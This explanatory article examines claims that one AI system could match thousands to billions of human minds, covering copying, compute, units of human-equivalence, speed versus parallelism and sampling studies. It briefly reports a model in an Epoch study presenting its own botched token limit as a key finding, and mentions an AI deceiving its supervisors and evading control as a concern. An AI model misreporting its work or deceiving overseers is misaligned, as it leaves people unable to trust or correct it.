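# How one AI system could equal thousands, millions or billions of human minds

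## Background: one model, many copies

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is a large file of numbers. A company that has the file and enough computer chips can run many copies at once, each working on a different problem, often faster than a person would. Several researchers and heads of AI companies have concluded that a single AI system could one day do the mental work of thousands or millions of people, and eventually more than all of humanity combined. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the idea its best-known name, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he uses in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

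No such system exists yet. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI systems completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. OpenAI still considered humans central to the work. The claim that one system could equal millions of minds is a forecast about both how good a single copy will become and how many copies there will be. The second part is less familiar, and it rests on the fact that software can be copied.

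### Why hardware sets the number

An AI developer pays to train a model only once. During training, the developer adjusts the model's numbers using an enormous body of text and practice problems until the outputs are good enough. The trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, so the expense after training is in running it. A country that needs another thousand doctors, by contrast, has to wait for a thousand people to grow up and go through medical school, and has to pay for each education separately.

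A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. To produce each token, chips run a calculation on all the text so far, using the numbers that make up the model. The new token is then added to the text, and the calculation repeats. Inference compute is the computing power used to run the model in this way, rather than to train it. A copy, or instance, is one running process of the trained model with its own task and its own context. The context is the instructions, documents and earlier work available to that copy. Two copies of the same model start with identical knowledge and differ only in their contexts. An agent is a model connected to software that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and returns the results to it, so that it can take many steps in a row without human involvement.

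Every token takes computing power, so the supply of chips limits how many copies can run at once. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on the moral standing of such minds, says that software can be copied exactly and quickly "provided computer hardware is available".

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work), while each running instance needs only a few dozen. When training ends, the same chips can run the model. If 30,000 chips trained a model and each instance takes 30, they can run a thousand instances. That is far short of millions, partly because Epoch counts each loaded set of the model's numbers as one instance. A loaded model normally serves many separate streams of work at once, so a thousand instances can support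 far more than a thousand copies. However, chips that are running copies are not available to train the next model, so the developer has to choose how to use them.

Epoch also argues that the ability to train once and run many times gives AI an economic advantage that no human workforce has. Call the computing power spent on training *T* and the computing power spent on running copies *I*. Epoch makes two assumptions:

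- With *T* fixed, doubling *I* doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work.
- A developer can trade one kind of computing for the other: a model with *x* times less training produces the same output if it gets *x^c* times more inference compute, for some constant *c*.

Trading away all of *T* in this way makes output proportional to *I* × *T^c*. Epoch's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If *c* is exactly 1, doubling both *I* and *T* quadruples output, because the developer has twice as many copies and each unit of inference compute yields twice as much. A human economy also gains from better methods, but it cannot copy its trained workers.

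This result depends on assumptions whose limits Epoch acknowledges. The tradeoff between training and running a model typically holds over only a few orders of magnitude. Epoch also builds a simple growth model on this formula, in which output grows in proportion to the number of AI workers, and it lists that assumption among the model's unrealistic features. The assumption is reasonable for a million unrelated customer queries, but much more doubtful for a single project in which most steps have to wait for earlier ones.

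### Where the idea comes from

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with the cleverest individual, not with mankind as a whole. Good expected further gains to come from self-improvement. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

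Good also responded to B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought that for twice the money it could probably be ultraintelligent. Copying also answers the objection, even if the machine has only ordinary ability. Bowden was comparing the price of one machine with the price of one brain, but a second copy of a software system costs only the hardware and electricity to run it.

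Three years earlier, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had come closer to the modern picture. He expected intelligent machines to communicate so well that they could act as a single machine, an advantage over human committees, which have to rely on slow speech. He thought that with tight enough communication it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". In a note, he wondered whether a brain above a certain size might face insurmountable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can, although he found other explanations of the limits of human intelligence more acceptable. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, which is some reason to treat dates in this literature with caution.

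Later writers studied copying in its own right. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences*, a paper on what digital minds could do that human minds cannot, cites Hanson's work from 1994 and 2008 on the economics of minds that can be copied. It also cites Shulman's 2010 work on how copying, deleting and restoring minds could improve coordination.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which also distinguishes superintelligence by speed, number and quality. *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, by AI Impacts, reproduces his list of ten advantages of digital minds. One is that software can quickly fill the available hardware with faithful copies of itself, whereas humans reproduce slowly, and their newborns are helpless and remember nothing their parents learned. Another is that a "copy clan", a group of near-identical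 programs with one goal, would avoid much of the friction in human organisations. Bostrom also imagines a billion copies that periodically synchronise their memories, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour, but he notes that this requires a standard format for memories.

Developers now copy models just as Bostrom described. It is still conjecture that a billion copies could share their memories every hour, or that the copies in a clan would work in harmony.

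### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Amodei first set out his version in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated the definition in January 2026. By "powerful AI" he means a model, probably similar in form to today's language models, with all of the following properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
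- It has every interface that a person working remotely has, among them text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and uses them more skilfully than the most capable humans.
- It can accept a task that takes hours, days or weeks and carry it out on its own, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body apart from the computer, but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through one.
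- The resources that trained it can run millions of instances, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or other software may hold it back.
- The copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or together, as human collaborators would, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

Only the last two conditions in Amodei's definition concern number, speed and organisation, and they matter little unless the others are met. A million copies of a model that cannot finish a week's work unaided could not do the work of a million employees. The definition therefore requires much more than the ability to run many processes in a data centre.

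It is also imprecise about the numbers. Amodei supports "millions" only by remarking that the figure matches the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027, and he gives no calculation. The 50 million people in the 2026 essay are an illustration. He asks the reader to imagine a country of that size, where everyone is more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and to consider what a national security adviser should make of it. His speeds vary as well. He defines the speed as 10 to 100 times human speed, but a later sentence gives both "hundreds of times faster" and ten cognitive actions for each human one. If the number of copies and their speed simply multiply, 50 million copies would match the thinking time of 500 million people at ten times human speed, and of 5 billion people, well over half the human race, at a hundred times.

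Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be one to two years away, but could also be considerably further off. His main reason for thinking it could come soon is that models have improved steadily for a decade as developers added computing power and training tasks. This improvement in the model's ability would have to continue for some time before his first three conditions held.

### How much one copy can do

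The most widely cited measure of that ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an AI agent will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs agents on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the fitted success rate crosses 50%.

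The figure measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent keeps running; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Adding up small jobs does not increase it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them. A thousand-hour task in METR's sense is closer to debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault. More copies help with the thousand problems but may do little for the debugging, unless they can divide the work in a way that people have not found.

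*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, put the horizon of leading models at around 110 minutes. Amodei cites a later METR result of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026 it brought in much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that, on these tasks, models remained weaker at work that called for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and running more copies of the same model would not obviously have changed that.

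### From thousands to eight billion

Claims about the size of an AI workforce range from thousands to billions of human-equivalents. Thousands would match the research staff of a very large company. Millions would match the population of a country, which is Amodei's comparison, and about eight billion would match everyone alive. A forecast can be right that AI will equal thousands of people but badly wrong about whether it will equal billions.

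How many humans an AI system equals depends heavily on what counts as one human-equivalent, because models and people have different mixes of strengths. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software and research tasks, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A system might therefore match a million people at programming but very few at making coffee. Even for one kind of work, the count requires converting chips and tokens into hours of human labour, which depends on how fast each copy runs and how much of its output is usable.

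Whether the units add up is a separate question. A million copies answering a million strangers provide a large service, but to amount to one mind, or even one organisation, they would have to share what they learn and avoid repeating each other's mistakes. Even if they did, it would still be an open question how much they could accomplish in research, planning or control, where an experiment may take a month however many minds are waiting for the result.

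## What counts as one human-equivalent mind

Anyone who claims that an AI system equals a million people needs a unit, and at least four are in use: finished work, the amount of thinking that went into it, the computing power used for that thinking, and the number of jobs an employer could fill without hiring anyone. For the same system, one count can be in the tens of millions while another is zero.

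### Four units

The most practical unit is equal output on a stated task. To use it, choose a kind of task, such as translating a contract, and a standard that the result must meet. Then:

output count = acceptable results per day from the whole system ÷ acceptable results per day from one person

The standard matters because a system that produces a million useless translations a day does not do the work of even one human translator. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that sets such a standard for freelance projects. The test's main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). On 10 November 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had a rate of 41.3%, according to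 the Dutch news report *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026).

At that rate, a company that put 10,000 such projects a day through the model would get about 4,100 acceptable results. The projects took people 29 hours on average, or a little over three and a half working days, so matching that daily output would take roughly 15,000 freelancers. The number of freelancers would be lower if the model succeeds mainly on the shorter projects, and someone would still have to pick out the 5,900 failures.

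Equal thinking leaves results aside and counts words:

thinking count = tokens the system produces per day ÷ tokens one person thinks per day

Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. It counts thought rather than speech or writing because people think far more than they speak or write. The weak point is the assumption that a model and a person get the same amount done per token. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A person thinks about 30,000 tokens in that time, so the model needed roughly 3 to 30 times as many. In translation, however, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

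Equal computation compares chips with brains. The usual measure is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on two numbers:

brain count = FLOP per second available to the system ÷ FLOP per second of one human brain

Epoch AI uses 10^15 FLOP per second as its estimate of the brain's computing power, and warns that this figure is hard to pin down. Even a precise figure would measure only capacity, so chips running a bad program would count as the same number of brains as the same chips running the best model in the world.

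Full replacement is the number of people an employer could do without. A job consists of several tasks, and a replacement has to do all of them as well as the employer expects of a person. Let *w₁*, *w₂* and so on be the shares of a worker's time that go to each task, and *N₁*, *N₂* and so on the output counts the system would reach if all its chips worked on that task alone. If the system divides its chips so that every part of the job keeps pace,

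replacement count = 1 ÷ (*w₁*/*N₁* + *w₂*/*N₂* + …)

Suppose a job is half programming and half negotiating with suppliers, and the system equals 10 million people at programming but only 1,000 at negotiating. By the formula, the system could replace about 2,000 people in that job, because nearly all the chips would be needed for negotiating. If the system cannot negotiate at all, it cannot replace anyone in that job, no matter how well it programs.

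Ajeya Cotra describes the strictest version of replacement in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI. She imagines a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died, so it would have to run the power stations, mines and chip factories as well as the data centres. In early 2026, she thought that AI systems clearly lacked the abilities this would take, but that such a population was more likely than not to exist within ten years.

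Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was generating about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, when GPT-5 was its leading model. The four units turn that one operation into very different workforces:

| Unit | What one human-equivalent takes | Count for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal output (METR's software tasks) | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Equal thinking | 240,000 tokens a day | about 80 million |
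| Equal computation | 10^15 FLOP per second | about 100,000 |
| Full replacement | Every task in the job, to a human standard | Zero for any job with a task GPT-5 cannot do |

The output figure covers only tasks that GPT-5 can complete. Epoch warns against reading it as a number of jobs, since people can do many things that AI systems cannot do with any amount of computing power. The brain count depends on the number of hours counted per day. Epoch compares the chips with brains that run all day and night, but counts only eight hours of human thinking a day. Using eight hours for the brain comparison too would raise the count from 100,000 to about 300,000.

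### The pocket calculator and the last 5%

A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers almost instantly, while a person with pencil and paper needs several minutes, so its output count at multiplication is high. Its thinking count is zero, and its brain count is close to zero. It cannot replace an accountant, who also has to decide what to multiply and explain the answer to a client. It can replace only people whose whole job is arithmetic. Observatories and laboratories once employed such people, known as computers, to do sums by hand all day, and machines took over their work.

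A model that can do 95% of a job is harder to classify. Suppose it does its share almost instantly and people do the rest. Each person can then do up to 20 times as much work, so an office of 100 can do the work of up to 2,000. More copies of the model would not raise that figure, because the 100 people already spend all their time on the remaining 5%. Without them, the office would finish no work. The model has added up to 1,900 human-equivalents of output without fully replacing anyone.

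The factor of 20 assumes that people know which 5% to do. If the model's failures look like its successes, someone has to check everything. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found failures of this kind in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave AI models work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, a mistake that only a reader who understood the experiment would have caught.

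Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models on Epoch's tasks, and none of them met the standard for employees either.

At Anthropic, AI agents work more hours than people but still need a lot of human attention, so an hour of agent time adds much less than an hour from an extra colleague. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents' total hours overtook those of human staff in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed individually were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. Yet agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions that went to setting up, directing and supervising AI also rose, from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

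### Whether each copy has to be a genius

A thousand average researchers may never find what one genius finds. Let *p* be the chance that an average researcher makes a particular discovery in a year. If *n* of them work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand researchers have a 63% chance. If *p* is zero because the discovery needs an idea that none of them could have, even a million researchers working separately will not make it. Copies of a single model may have a lower chance of success than the formula gives, since they are likely to overlook the same things.

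Whether "equal to *n* geniuses" requires each copy to be a genius therefore depends on the work. The copies need not be geniuses if the work divides into ordinary pieces, since a thousand competent proofreaders will get through more pages than any genius. For a discovery that only a genius could make, either a single copy must be capable of it or the copies must achieve together what none could alone, which may not be possible. Amodei uses the stricter reading in his "country of geniuses", because he requires better than Nobel-level ability of the model, and so of every copy. Fifty million competent graduates would not qualify, even if they published more papers than all the Nobel laureates in history.

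A recent success in mathematics shows that even one piece of genius-level work can be hard to count. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof after a day of checks with several independent programs.

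Alpöge says he directed the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because the result came from a person and a model working together, it does not show what either could have done alone.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* also describes a competing 900-page draft proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI assistance and which mathematicians are still working through. If his proof holds up, Alpöge and Claude together will have matched the output of one person on this problem. That would be remarkable for a machine, but it would not show how many mathematicians, let alone other workers, the same chips could replace.

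### Why the number depends on the task

Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the human standard on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the median job had paid $200. Welingelichte Kringen reports that AI models do best at making sound effects, logos and written reports, and at finding and organising data. They do worst when many files have to be consistent, as in a three-dimensional model of a house that must be right from every side. Programming projects often fail too.

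OpenAI's models are also uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of eleven fields, from chip design to law, but called it bad at software engineering, one of the eleven. The blogger thezvi found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

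With abilities this uneven, any single number depends on how much weight each task gets. A system might equal 10 million people at mathematics and none at architectural drawing. Its average is 5 million if both tasks count equally and 9 million if mathematics gets 90% of the weight. The same system could replace no one in a job that requires both skills.

Comparisons between two models have the same problem. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on several tests. Fable scored about 7% higher than Astra on a coding test (69.9% to 65.5%), but more than twice as high on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot (64.9% to 29.8%).

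Disputes over artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that is generally about as capable as people, depend on similar choices. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, points out that some definitions require AI to match people and others to exceed them, and that some cover all tasks and others only most. Because AI's skills are so uneven, it could meet some of these definitions years before others. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts on most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition. He adds that his definition leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve.

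Epoch AI replies that the count becomes more meaningful as AI takes over a wider range of tasks. In the replacement formula, a task's value rises from zero to a positive number when AI becomes able to do it, and a job's replacement count is positive once none of its tasks has a value of zero. Epoch adds that the count would then be a lower bound on AI's economic impact, since AI would also do things that no person could.

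The range of work that AI can do is widening quickly. The best automation rate in the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. But the index leaves out manual work, conversations with clients and projects that last for months, so its 41% rate can't be applied to all remote work. Even when a system can do every task in a job, the number of workers it could replace depends mostly on the tasks it does worst.

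### "1000x smarter"

Alexandr Wang, a co-author of the Remote Labor Index paper, co-founded the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November 2026, two days after the release of the Riemann proof, he wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving. In the long passage quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He was describing a possible future system, and he gave no unit for the multiple in that passage.

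It is also unclear which humans Wang meant. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) summarises the comparison as one with "a human", but Wang wrote "humans", which could mean typical people, the best expert in each field or everyone together. A system equal to a thousand typical people would be very different from one equal to a thousand times the world's population, or about eight trillion people.

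None of the units defined above gives the phrase a satisfactory meaning. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 already equalled far more than a thousand people in output on some software tasks and in words of thought, and that its chips far exceeded a thousand brains in computation. Wang was warning about something still to come, so he cannot have meant any of these. Full replacement comes closer, because he wrote "in every field". A system that could do the work of a thousand experts in each field would have a definite and enormous capability. But doing the work of a thousand good physicists is not the same as being a thousand times smarter than one of them.

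Tests of ability do not supply a unit either. Psychologists set the average IQ at 100 and assign other scores by how people rank in the population. An IQ of 150 is rare, but it does not mean one and a half times the average intelligence, and an IQ of 100,000 would be meaningless. Percentage scores stop at 100%, so Fable 5.2's 41.3% on freelance projects can rise by a factor of at most about 2.4.

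Wang's underlying argument does not depend on the number. Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Wang considers the Riemann hypothesis perhaps the most intellectually demanding problem humanity has ever devised, and AI research much less demanding. Wang concludes that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate AI research. In other fields, he says, they still lack specialist know-how, "plumbing" (the practical connections to tools and data) and experimentation.

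This reasoning assumes that problems lie on a single line from easy to hard, so that whoever solves the hardest can solve the rest. The uneven results above are evidence against that assumption. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A model that mistakes its own faulty set-up for a discovery also seems to be limited more by its judgment than by the software around it. On the other hand, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year shows that some gaps close fast, and an improvement to the model reaches every copy. Wang's worry about control also doesn't depend on the factor of a thousand. A system only somewhat better than the best people at breaking into computers and deceiving its supervisors could be hard to control, even if it couldn't produce usable architectural drawings.

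## Speed, number and quality

An AI system could outperform a person by thinking faster, by dividing the work among many copies, or by having better ideas. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives each of these its own name. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, quote his definitions:

- A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
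- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system.
- A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

Companies, governments and scientific fields already consist of many smaller intellects, so a million AI copies that only matched a large company would not count as collective superintelligence.

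Bostrom's simplest example of a fast mind is a software emulation of a human brain. In the passage, which Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed equal 40,000 hours of human thought, or about four and a half years without sleep. To such a mind, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet.

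Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that existing hardware is fast enough to think far faster than a person. On their web page *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they note that transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second at most. Even if a chip needed a thousand operations in a row to do the work of one neural signal, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Their argument is about what is physically possible with the right program, not how fast a language model will run. Amodei forecasts a much lower speed, 10 to 100 times that of a human.

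### Which form can replace which

A mind running at 1,000 times human speed can do the work of 1,000 people by doing their tasks one after another, and it spends no time on meetings. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the three forms of superintelligence, suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as quickly. A group might still have an advantage because its members bring different knowledge and approaches, although a single fast mind could also try different approaches at different times.

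More workers cannot always substitute for faster ones. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately would find it only slightly sooner than one. Extra workers speed up parallel work, which they can do at the same time, but not serial work, in which each step needs the result of the step before.

Most projects contain both kinds. If the parallel part divides perfectly among the copies,

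time = serial work ÷ speed + parallel work ÷ (number of copies × speed)

Suppose a project needs 1,000 person-years of work, 50 of which must be done in sequence, and a copy at human speed does one person-year of work in a year. A million such copies would finish the parallel work in about eight hours, but the sequential work would still take 50 years, with nearly all the copies idle. One mind at 1,000 times human speed would finish the whole project in a year. A thousand copies at 100 times human speed would need half a year for the sequential work and three or four days for the rest.

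A million copies of an AI system working at human speed can do a million person-years of work each year, a thousand times as much as a single copy working at a thousand times human speed. Many estimates of AI workforces multiply the number of copies by their speed, but this product doesn't show how quickly they could finish a long chain of steps that must be done in order. Fifty million copies at ten times human speed have the same product as 5 million at a hundred times, but the 5 million would finish such a chain ten times sooner.

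Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If 5% of the work has to be done in sequence, adding workers can speed up a project at most 20-fold. The office of 100 faced the same limit because of the last 5% of its job.

Spare copies can sometimes shorten a chain by working ahead. If each step has ten possible results, all known in advance, some copies can start on the next step for all ten. The number of cases grows tenfold with each further step, so a million copies could work on only six steps at once. That would cut the 50 years to a little over eight at best. In research, the possible results are often unknown until someone gets them, which makes working ahead impossible.

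Speed loses much of its advantage when a project has to wait for the physical world. Commenters in the reading group mention components that engineers must run for days or months to judge their reliability, and drugs whose effects take years to appear in patients. Adding waiting time that no amount of thinking can shorten changes the example as follows:

| Workforce | No waiting | 2 years of waiting | 10 years of waiting |
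|---|---|---|---|
| A million copies at human speed | 50 years | 52 years | 60 years |
| One mind at 1,000 times human speed | 1 year | 3 years | 11 years |
| 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed | 0.5 years | 2.5 years | 10.5 years |

The single fast mind finishes 50 times sooner than the million slow copies if the task involves no waiting, but only about five and a half times sooner if it includes ten years of waiting. In the second case, making the thousand copies ten times faster still would save about five and a half months out of ten and a half years.

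### Whether number can buy quality

According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A large group of ordinary minds might fail to solve a problem but still design a better mind that solves it. Whether a group can solve the problem directly is a separate question, which researchers can test on a small scale with language models.

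The simplest method is repeated sampling: run a model many times on the same problem and keep one of the answers. As with the thousand average researchers, enough independent attempts make at least one success likely, even if each has only a 5% chance. But somebody then has to find the correct answer among the wrong ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, separate the two steps:

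chance of a correct final answer = chance that at least one attempt is correct × chance of choosing a correct attempt when there is one

Picking one of the answers at random brings the chance of a correct answer back to 5%. Repeated sampling therefore works best when answers are easy to check, such as programs a computer can run or proofs it can verify. It helps much less with a business strategy, because nobody can tell which of a hundred plans is best without carrying them out.

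Instead of checking answers, a system can use voting, in which the copies answer separately and the most common answer wins. Suppose 40% of attempts give the correct answer and 30% agree on a particular wrong one. With enough votes, the correct answer is almost certain to win. If the percentages are reversed, adding copies makes the wrong answer almost certain to win.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain from repeated sampling on 167 programming problems. Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% with a single attempt and 77.8% when the researchers kept the best of eight. They chose the best using hidden tests, which an ordinary user would not have, so 77.8% is the most that any method of choosing among those attempts could achieve.

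If every problem had been equally hard for the model, eight independent attempts, each with a 62.2% chance of success, would have solved more than 99.9% of them. The actual figure was lower because the model's failures clustered on particular problems. Extra attempts helped a lot with problems the model sometimes solved, but little with those it almost never solved.

Yang and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the way a program is chosen from several candidates. Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 problems, giving 500 sets of candidates. Choosing the program that passed the most public example tests gave a correct result in 453 cases. When the same model read its three programs and picked one, 376 were correct. Most of that gap arose because the model often failed to return a usable choice, rather than because it judged poorly. Keeping the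 first available program in those cases recovered 61 correct results. In mathematics, where the models had no tests to run, judging and voting did about equally well, with 186 and 182 correct out of 292.

The same experiment compared inexpensive models that had extra attempts with a single attempt by a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best of the inexpensive models overall:

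| Type of task | Flash, one attempt | Flash, best result with several attempts or plans | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 76.7% | 86.7% | 95.0% |
| Competition programming | 99.0% | 99.0% | 93.0% |
| Work across several apps | 48.7% | 51.2% | 92.5% |
| Work at a command line | 10.0% | 10.0% | 43.3% |

In mathematics, extra attempts closed about half the gap, but Flash then cost about 18 cents a problem, against 10 cents for Opus, the better model. In programming, Flash was already ahead with a single attempt, at less than half the price. Extra thinking barely helped with apps and the command line. On those tasks an action can change the system permanently, so the researchers had Flash draft several plans and carry out only one. That is a weaker test of the effect of number than letting every copy try the task in its own environment.

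Combining many attempts may work better than choosing one of them. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed flat, at 22.7%, 22.2% and 22.6%, as voting was given more computing power. Even with 18 votes and 1.5 times the computing power, voting scored 12.8 percentage points lower than a method that made eight attempts and then briefly trained the model on useful parts of their reasoning. When all the attempts were wrong, voting could only score zero, but the training method did better. Wrong attempts can evidently contain parts of a right answer, so a group that combines its members' partial ideas may solve problems that none of them could solve alone.

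### More copies or more thought per copy

A developer can use computing power to run more copies of an AI or to make each copy think longer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls the first breadth, meaning more parallel computing, and the second depth, meaning more sequential computing. If a developer's chips can produce 10 billion tokens a day, they can support a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each or 10,000 attempts of a million tokens each. At the same speed, each long attempt takes 100 times as long as a short one, because a model needs each token before it can produce the next.

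A model that reasons for longer can build on its intermediate results, which it cannot do across separate attempts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple way to make a model keep reasoning. When the model is about to stop, the software blocks the stop marker and adds the word "Wait", which prompts the model to reconsider. In tests, accuracy rose as the model reasoned for longer.

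Whether computing power is better spent on many short attempts or one long one depends on the problem. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared two versions of one model on three programming benchmarks. One version made eight short attempts, with public tests used to choose among them, and the other made a single attempt with long reasoning. On one benchmark, the accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points, and the short attempts took less than half the time and energy. On another, the long attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and 1.64 times faster. On the third, the short attempts were 1.3 points more accurate and used similar resources.

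Gu and colleagues found that independent attempts worked better than showing a model its own earlier answer and asking it to try again, in both mathematics and programming. This was mainly because the models explored less once they had seen an answer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on one problem eight times in a row, its fifth, seventh and eighth answers contained the same faulty program. The longer context was not the main cause, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code did not reduce accuracy. A chain of thought is only useful if the later steps add something, and newer models may be better at this than the 2025 models in the experiment.

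How many human minds an AI system equals depends partly on how long it must reason to match them. If a model must reason for 100 times as long as usual to reach expert level, the same chips can support only a hundredth as many experts as its usual token use would suggest. The first systems to match the best human experts might therefore be few and slow, even if the same hardware could run a very large number of less capable copies.

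### Whether minds can be better in kind

The usual argument for quality superintelligence compares humans with other animals. A chimpanzee cannot follow a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, and neither could a thousand chimpanzees given a thousand years. If two related species can differ this much, some possible mind might surpass ours by as much. Bostrom sees no reason to think that evolution stopped at the best mind that biology allows. He suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because they got there first (quoted in *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, organism.earth).

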